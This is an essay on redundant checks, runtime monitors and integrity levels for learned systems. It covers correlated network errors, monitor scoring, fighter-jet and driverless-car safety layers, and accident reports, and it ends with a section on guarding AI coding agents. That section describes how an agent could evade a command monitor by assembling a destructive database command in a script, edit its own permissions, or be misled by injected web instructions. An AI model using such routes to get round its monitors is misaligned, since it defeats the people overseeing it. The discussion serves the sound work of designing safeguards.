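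That excess is smaller than in 1986, but many programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and the failing inputs were identical in 121 of the 210 pairs they form. The main cause was a geometric shortcut. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents computed the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

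Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful, and on average it is. However, the groups that did fail had about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group, because voting removed the isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one, so an assessor approving one particular group can't rely on the average.

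Two checks can be even less independent if they share data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which two verification paths imported the same table of status codes. If the table defined a code incorrectly, both paths misread it in the same way, and no input could make them disagree. Researchers found the errors by consulting the data provider's own definitions.

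### Redundant neural networks

Neural networks that do the same job often share training data as well as a specification. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect with small networks on labelled images of handwritten letters (from EMNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and machines (from CIFAR10). They trained networks in pairs and varied the training images, the networks' structure and the method of setting their initial weights. The table shows the correlation between the two networks' errors. Independent errors would give 0, and errors on exactly the same images would give 1.

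| What differed within the pair | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Structure and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the networks on separate images was the only change that made much difference. In the most diverse pair for letters, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.58 between their errors, the second network is wrong on about 62% of the images that the first gets wrong.

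Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. For the most diverse pair on letters, the correlation was 0.27 in the most uncertain group but at least 0.90 in the five most confident groups. Confident errors are probably rare, but a monitor that relies on disagreement between two networks would miss most of them.

The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation between the networks' mistakes by penalising each network for giving weight to the other's wrong answers. On letters, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation from about 0.7 to about 0.5 and made the pair's combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

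Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. This roughly approximates using several kinds of sensor, but five views of one clean digit cannot reproduce fog that affects a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues report in detail is 0.07, and it applies only to the most uncertain eighth of the letters after training with the moderate penalty. The corresponding figure for photographs was 0.21. Even 0.07 would be far too high for the safety argument, because the probability that both networks fail is roughly the correlation times the probability that one fails. In the example based on German road deaths, keeping most of the saving in testing would require a correlation of about 0.000014,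 which is each network's chance of failing in a kilometre. At 0.07, each network would need about a billion test kilometres instead of 260,000.

Later work mostly confirms this result but refines it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also used CIFAR10. Networks of the same type made strongly correlated errors, but the errors of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were only weakly correlated with those of simpler networks and decision trees. Changing the type of model may therefore help more than changing its layers. However, the experiment used only 2,000 training images and was not designed for high accuracy, and a simple model that recognises images badly would be a poor second channel.

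Redundancy looks less promising for language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and warns that buying models from different companies does not make them independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work in which polling several models amplified their shared misconceptions.

### Two networks that must agree

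Some designers use a second network as a monitor and accept an answer only if both networks give it. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks that differed in numerical precision were wrong on 42 and 49 images when used alone. They gave the same wrong digit on 21 images and disagreed on 46. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.2 images.

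The comparison therefore caught half of the first network's errors. That network and a structurally simpler one shared 19 errors but disagreed 158 times. Whether either pair would make a machine safer depends on what the machine does when the networks disagree, and Doran and Reif did not test a fallback.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so its detection rate alone is not much use. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

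- *Safety gain* is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
- *Residual hazard* is the amount that remains.
- *Availability cost* is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, every wrong output counts as one unit of hazard. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, and residual hazard is the share on which it accepts one. Together they equal the network's error rate. Availability cost is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a correct output.

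Guerin and colleagues show how misleading this version can be. They simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a learned detector, with a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran 53 simulations, most with smoke, glare, noise or another disturbance, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

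| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors in image-by-image scoring and raised few false alarms, but in simulated driving it prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%. Many detector errors, such as missing a pedestrian far from the car's path, would not lead to a collision, so catching them does not make the car safer. If false alarms affect 6.5% of images and are spread evenly, one occurs about every 15 images, and in this simulation a single alarm ended the drive. A car that could resume would lose less time. The simulation also overstates the monitor's benefit because the car stopped instantly, whereas a real car needs the alarm early enough to brake.

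Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored every candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone chose. Rejecting a good site is dangerous if no other safe site is available.

### Monitors for a landing camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that finds the runway during landing. They compared three monitors:

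- The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach path for which engineers designed the system, which is part of its operational design domain.
- Another compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with their range in the training images.
- A third examines the network's internal values and looks for patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

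The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. The final column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
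| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly half of the errors. But they also reject 39% of the correct outputs, so acceptance by the combined system only lowers the chance that the network is wrong from 20.2% to 17.7%. Used alone, the position and image monitors are barely better than rejecting images at random. The position monitor's result is more excusable, because it is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path even if the network is right.

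The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor of its internal values caught only 6% of those errors. This is a problem for a safety case because a disturbance that disrupts the network can also disrupt a monitor that depends on the network's internal values.

The image monitor caught every error under the strongest noise and under moderate and strong defocus, but only by rejecting every image. Rejecting every image is acceptable if such conditions are rare and another landing aid is available. Under a medium level of "frosted" blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the errors, so it did not detect every kind of degraded image.

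Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use. The experiment scores single images and has no controller, crew or fallback, so it does not show how many landings would go wrong. A real approach produces a long sequence of images. Later images might correct an isolated error, but an error that lasted for the whole approach would be much worse. The researchers also chose which conditions to test. A monitor's score for artificial fog is weak evidence of how it would perform on a wet runway at sunset, or on a road that looks like a runway, if those conditions were not tested.

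### An aircraft taxiing with a badly trained network

Collins Aerospace built a more complete system, with monitors that could slow or stop a taxiing aircraft. It was part of a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and, according to Collins Aerospace, used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway while avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway.

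*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the monitors made their own estimates of the aircraft's position. The preferred estimate came from satellite navigation. If that was unavailable or less accurate, the system used conventional software that detects the centreline in camera images, and if neither was available, it used inertial sensors. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the network's training data, to help the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or stop.

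The system chose whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt based on the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The software that selected a monitor and chose the response was derived from formal specifications and proven to meet them.

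The engineers created a defect by training one network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The poorly trained network behaved unsafely, as intended, when it ran without runtime assurance, but the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe when runtime assurance was added. Cofer's slides don't give the number of runs, departures from the taxiway or unnecessary stops, so the monitors' safety gain and loss of availability can't be compared with those in the landing study.

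The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, from detecting an error to stopping in time. It provides less evidence about whether the monitors are independent. The conventional vision software processes the same kind of scene as the network, so low sun or a worn centreline could affect both. The system also uses the visual estimate to correct the satellite position and sometimes to initialise the inertial one, so a wrong visual estimate could spread to the other monitors.

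The engineers also knew which training images were missing. Changing the time of day produces an error that satellite navigation can easily detect, because shadows don't affect satellites. Tests with such faults cannot reveal a gap that nobody thought of, or a wrong line in the runway database. Cofer questions more broadly whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, but if a satellite position is accurate enough to check the network's steering, it might also be accurate enough to steer the aircraft without the network.

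### Learned controllers in a fighter aircraft

Learned controllers have also flown a full-sized fighter, the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for research. DARPA and the Air Force began flying it with AI agents in December 2022, and in September 2023 an agent flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the agent and take over, but DARPA reported in 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. The programme had made 21 test flights by then and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

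This result is impressive for the agents but is weak evidence about the protection around them. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 13% of flights need an intervention. That calculation also assumes that every flight used the same software, which they did not. A dogfight in which nobody takes over also cannot show whether a pilot would have noticed a dangerous manoeuvre in time to recover from it.

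## Deployed systems and accident reports

The monitor-and-fallback system with the best service record protects fighter aircraft from the mistakes of their human pilots. Driverless cars now have similar systems around learned components, but their developers publish little about the integrity of each part. Accident investigators have published much more detail about systems that failed.

### A last-second recovery for fighter aircraft

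In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

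The system relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, the US Air Force research laboratory that helped develop it. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control. On the F-16 it always flies the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and it hands back control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise this one from their training.

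In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified advanced controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) makes the same comparison, with the pilot as the "black-box complex function" and conventional software as the monitor.

The developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". One reason to put collisions last is that pilots can switch the system off, which removes all its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make them do so.

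To decide which automatic recoveries are needless, the developers of the ground collision avoidance system measured the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before the time left fell below that limit, so a recovery that starts later should not interrupt an alert pilot. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive".

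For example, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 320 metres of height in the pull-up, if we ignore the roll. It descends about 146 metres a second, so it loses another 220 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system has to start the recovery between about 320 and 540 metres above the ground, which is low enough not to annoy the pilot but high enough to avoid a crash.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In early December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL had counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, so either saves have become rarer or the published count is out of date.

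More than 600 F-16s are equipped, so 12 saves in 12 years is about one save per 600 aircraft-years. If each aircraft had one false fly-up every ten years, there would be 60 false fly-ups for every save. This helps explain the low priority of preventing collisions, since people will leave on a monitor for very rare dangers only if it has almost no false alarms.

A count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 test flights, with no failures. If those tests were representative, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one fly-up in 550 fails, a failure rate in the SIL 2 band. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%. If that figure covers every way the system can fail to prevent a crash, it corresponds only to SIL 1, although the system would still prevent 49 of 50 crashes.

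This problem is unusually suitable for a monitor because the terrain doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and climbing is nearly always safe. The developers also left out the harder cases, so the system does not trigger during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It also stays off if a subsystem it needs has failed. These gaps are reasonable when a competent pilot is flying, but they would be much riskier if the monitor were the main protection against a learned controller.

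AFRL's Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, considers ground collisions "essentially solved" for the main US versions of the aircraft. Israel and the US Navy now plan to install the system, according to Aviation Week. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of a safety filter based on barrier functions on the X-62A, the F-16 that has carried learned controllers.

### Checking layers in driverless cars

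Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, uses a learned model to propose the car's path. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). A separate layer therefore checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

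That layer is more complex than the monitors in the safety standards. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it a "separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the part of the model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If that part fails to represent a pedestrian, it could plan a path through the pedestrian and give the checking layer no signal that the path is unsafe.

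Waymo may have good reason to use a partly learned checker, because a checker without information about lanes or other drivers' intentions has to brake far too often. But neither document specifies an integrity level, and a D(D) + QM(D) split would require ASIL D evidence for the partly learned checker. Waymo bases its case for safety on simulation, driving data and expert review of the whole system.

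In a product brief for the driving platform it sells to other manufacturers, NVIDIA (2025) shows a large end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a plan, next to a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning. Guardrails and anomaly checks determine whether the car follows the model's validated plan or a fallback plan. This design is close to the Simplex architecture. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its newer Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

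NVIDIA discloses more about integrity levels than Waymo does. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 operating system and its development process to ASIL D. The operating system can help isolate the guardrails from the learned model, but it cannot make them detect a bad plan. NVIDIA's page on its driving software, NVIDIA DRIVE AV, calls the second stack "safety-certified" without giving a level, and the brief gives no level for the end-to-end model.

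The fallback also depends on the product. In NVIDIA's driver-assistance systems, a failure returns control to the driver. In its more automated systems, the car must keep operating until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", according to the company's safety report. The same model therefore needs much more protection when there is no driver to take over.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, has published more of its mathematical reasoning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), the last of them a co-founder of the company, set out rules for safe driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One of the rules gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

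d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, a at 3, b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 43 metres. A learned planner can be required to obey this rule, but the protection it gives depends on how accurately the speeds and distances are measured.

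Mobileye relies on redundancy for perception. *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (2024) describes a primary system, a "guardian" that accepts or rejects its answer, and a fallback whose answer the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's. The arrangement fails only when at least two of the three are wrong. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the car uses the fallback's correct one. If only the guardian is wrong and rejects a good answer, the fallback's answer is still correct.

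The 2017 paper sets a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. If three systems failed independently with probability p per hour, the probability of at least two failing together would be about 3p², so the target would allow each to fail as often as once in 55,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by assuming two systems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. A correlation of 0.07, the lowest that Gottschalk and colleagues reported in detail for their networks, would make c nearly 4,000. Mobileye's separate camera and radar-lidar systems should do better than two networks given the same images, but supporting the argument requires measuring c in both good and bad weather.

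### What Waymo's crash record can show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence that the whole system avoids common kinds of crashes.

The fleet's injury-crash figure doesn't show how much the checking layer contributes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes on the same routes, and the fleet had 18. The planner could be as bad as the human drivers, with the checking layer preventing 82 crashes, or it could have had only 20 crashes by itself, with the layer preventing two.

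To show how well the layer that checks planned paths works, Waymo would have to publish how often it rejects a path and, from simulation, how many of the rejected paths would have led to a crash. Waymo would also have to count crashes on accepted paths and needless rejections. Guerin and colleagues propose measuring these effects for any monitor, as safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

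Even 270 million miles without a dangerous failure would not be enough to demonstrate the higher integrity levels. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that distance takes 13.5 million hours, so we could be 95% confident only that the rate of such failures was below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 20 times the ASIL D hardware target. Waymo also changed its software and service areas during those years, so the record does not come from one fixed system.

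On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

Injury statistics capture none of this. A monitor that checks only physics would accept a path into an empty closed lane, because the path breaks no braking-distance rule. Waymo's layer also checks traffic laws, but it can apply them only if some part of the system recognises the closure. Restricting where the cars may drive was a service-level fallback that people had to trigger.

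### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, conventional software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure this angle. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

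Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as a major failure condition, according to the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report* on Lion Air Flight 610 (2019). That rating corresponds to DAL C. A hazardous rating would have required a more rigorous failure analysis, which would have examined the reliance on one sensor more closely. MCAS followed its specification, so developing the same software to DAL A would not have prevented the crashes.

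The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so a response in four seconds would limit the movement to about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then start again. According to the US House transport committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

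The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing's other simulator tests were misleading because they simulated the tail movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The same fault therefore triggered the hazard and distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it, which is a common-cause failure between a component and its human monitor.

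Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack is actually too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors can't show which reading is right, but that is acceptable here because losing MCAS is much less dangerous than having it activate wrongly. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the rules for disclosing safety-critical systems to the FAA and ordered a review of the agency's assumptions about how pilots respond.

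### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the protective layers failed.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was ample time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

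The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. If the collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 miles an hour.

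The human operator was both the monitor and the fallback in the cases where the software would not brake hard. Uber assumed the operator would be watching the road, but the NTSB found that the operator was looking at a phone and turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. No standard provides a way to assign an ASIL to such an operator, and Uber had no measured failure rate for the role.

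The Volvo's own emergency braking would have been a more independent layer, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritize between two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the margin is wide enough to take the results seriously.

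Auto GCAS and Uber's software were both designed to avoid interfering needlessly. The developers of Auto GCAS measured when alert pilots act and made sure recovery still worked after that point. Uber's delay used up nearly all the remaining time, and the system then depended on a person who might not be alert.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed a radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also put two operators in each car and monitored their attention. The NTSB called for a more formal safety management system at Uber, and for regulators to assess developers' safety plans before testing.

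### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

After a minor collision, the car's fallback was to pull over, which was meant to bring it to a minimal-risk condition. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. If the software had recognised a frontal impact with a person, the car would have stayed where it was.

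The failed assumption was that the system would have correctly identified what it had hit when it selected the fallback. The fallback moved the car out of a stationary state, which is usually considered safe. Cruise had reason to include the manoeuvre, since stopped cars had blocked traffic and fire engines in San Francisco. But moving with a person underneath can kill, which is far worse than the delay caused by staying put unnecessarily. A fallback of this kind should therefore require positive evidence that the space under and around the car is clear.

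The fallback also depended on the perception system whose mistakes it was meant to handle. The car stopped again when drag on a wheel produced an abnormal speed signal. That signal did not depend on recognizing a person, but it came only after the car had moved 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a similar collision. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024. As with Uber, the public reports do not give an integrity level for the layer that failed.

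### From cases to failure rates

Case reports are useful for exposing assumptions that an integrity level does not record. Investigators had the logs and design documents, so they could trace these accidents to a response time, a disabled brake and a misclassified collision. Statistical testing of the same systems might have continued for years without revealing why they were dangerous.

Accident reports are much weaker evidence about frequency. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime of about 45 years if nobody fixed MCAS. The estimate assumed that 99 in 100 crews would cope with the failure. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

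Three crews are known to have faced this failure in service. One crew, flying the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash, recovered by switching off the motor that moved the tail. The other two crews crashed. If each crew had a 1% chance of losing the aircraft, the chance of at least two crashes in three such events would be about 3 in 10,000. The cases therefore cast serious doubt on the FAA's assumption, but they don't provide a reliable rate to replace it. Other crews may have coped without anyone investigating, and the Lion Air crew's success became widely known only because the next flight crashed.

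Accident reports also depend on what companies disclose. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had not clearly told regulators in their first meetings that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If regulators had relied on that account, any count of failed fallbacks from that period would have missed this one.

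## Arguments for and against integrity levels for AI agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads a company's files, edits its code and runs commands on its computers until it has finished a task. It does not move machinery, but it can delete a customer database in under a second. People who propose integrity levels for such agents may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The claims are that the vocabulary of levels is useful, that engineers can put a low-integrity agent inside high-integrity monitors and fallbacks, and that the failure rates in the SIL tables apply to agents.

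### The vocabulary

The vocabulary is the easiest part to apply to AI, because a level depends on the harm a failure could do and not on the technology. Braband and Schäbe argue that if an AI system performs a safety task, analysts can set its safety integrity level (SIL) in the usual way, because hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box. Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) applied the term to AI in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, presented at a workshop of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety.

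*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four fields under different names, including a lack of standard evaluations and too little use of formal verification together with runtime monitoring. It calls for a shared framework "analogous to the graded certification regimes" of aviation and road vehicles. These findings are a reason to grade agents in some way, but they do not show that the existing grades fit.

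Grading is useful even without the tables. One agent may write release notes while another, built on the same model, has access to the live database. Assigning a level to each function lets a company require much more evidence for the database agent.

### Six conditions, tried on a coding agent

Dividing the burden between an agent and the parts around it requires that:

- analysts can list the hazards
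- the monitor is simpler than the agent
- the monitor is independent of the agent
- the system has a safe state it can reach
- there is enough time to reach it
- the parts stay as they were when people assessed them.

The light curtain on a press protects against one hazard, whereas a coding agent can delete data, publish a password, introduce a security hole or run up a very large bill. Its next task may add hazards that nobody considered when approving the agent. Since no team can list every way a general-purpose agent could go wrong, it can instead list the assets it must not lose, such as the live database, and work out what could destroy each one. This gives the monitor specific assets to protect, although it leaves out harm to anything not on the list.

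Whether a monitor can be simple depends on where engineers put it. A monitor that reads each command before it runs could refuse any command containing DROP TABLE, the instruction that deletes a database table. But the agent can write a script that assembles this instruction from pieces. When the agent runs the script, the monitor receives only a request to run a file, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The check is much easier at the database itself, which receives the full instruction whatever script sent it.

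Independence is harder to achieve for an AI agent than for a press, whose controller cannot rewire the light curtain. A coding agent edits files, and one of those files may contain the agent's own permissions, so engineers have to keep the permissions under an account that the agent cannot use. If the monitor is a second language model, it may share much of the agent's training data, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could then mislead both.

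Refusing a command is normally safe because it leaves the database as it was, but stopping the agent halfway through a job may not be. If the agent has moved half the customer records to a new table, programs written for either table may fail. Databases solve this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all disappear, but a transaction can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

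The biggest advantage agents have over vehicles is the time available to stop a harmful action. A car at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres before its brakes respond, but a deletion command can be held in a queue for days. The delay helps only when a single command does the harm. Koch (2026) warns in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that an agent may look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result. For example, it could weaken a login check in one edit and remove the test for that check in another. Neither edit looks like an emergency, and the damage may come months later.

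The last condition is partly easier to meet than it looks, because engineers can replace the agent behind a strict permission gate without repeating the safety proof, just as they can retrain the network in a Simplex design. But safety still depends on the rate of dangerous commands. If a new version issues ten times as many and the gate misses the same share, losses rise tenfold. An agent can also change without a new model, because it may keep notes from earlier sessions and act on them later.

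An international meeting on AI safety that Singapore convened in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents. One of them, runtime assurance, addresses this problem by requiring that an agent's accumulated state and actions continue to satisfy the properties people validated before deployment. Under this principle, developers check new information before it enters the agent's long-term memory and save checkpoints so they can restore an earlier state. Companies that deploy agents isolate sessions and set thresholds for intervening. Monitoring for drift must run independently of the agent and cannot rely on the agent's own reports.

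In aviation, runtime assurance means a monitor and fallback that keep the aircraft safe whatever the main controller does. The runtime assurance principle for AI agents is more about whether the agent is still the one that people approved. Much of what an aviation engineer would call the fallback comes under a separate principle, interruptibility, which requires that people can pause, stop or reverse an agent and that the agent cannot interfere with their means of doing so. The runtime assurance principle sets no failure rate, so a company could follow it carefully without working out how often its monitor may miss a dangerous command.

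### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue in detail that the burden of assurance should fall on the parts around an AI system. They contrast two approaches. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. In the "dependability" approach, they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, or guards, some of which can be assured by conventional means. Most real projects fall between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the AI behaving well.

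They argue that n hours of testing without a failure give, on their own, only an even chance of another n hours without one. Developers of conventional software can predict further ahead because reviewers understand the design. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more. A new aircraft system with 10,000 hours of successful testing could then enter service with enough confidence to cover a small fleet's first 100,000 hours, and each year without a failure would support confidence in the next. Nobody understands the inside of a trained network well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults.

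A guard needs a model of the world to judge an action, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether engineers can build that model without AI. Engineers can do so for a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system reports its position, but mostly not for a self-driving car, whose guard has to recognise pedestrians. For systems like the car, they recommend layers. A crude conventional guard provides last-second protection and is the basis for assurance. An AI-based safety layer does not replace this guard, but acts earlier so that the guard's interventions are rare enough to tolerate. Around a coding agent, the AI layer could be a second model that reviews commands, and the crude guard could be the database's permission system.

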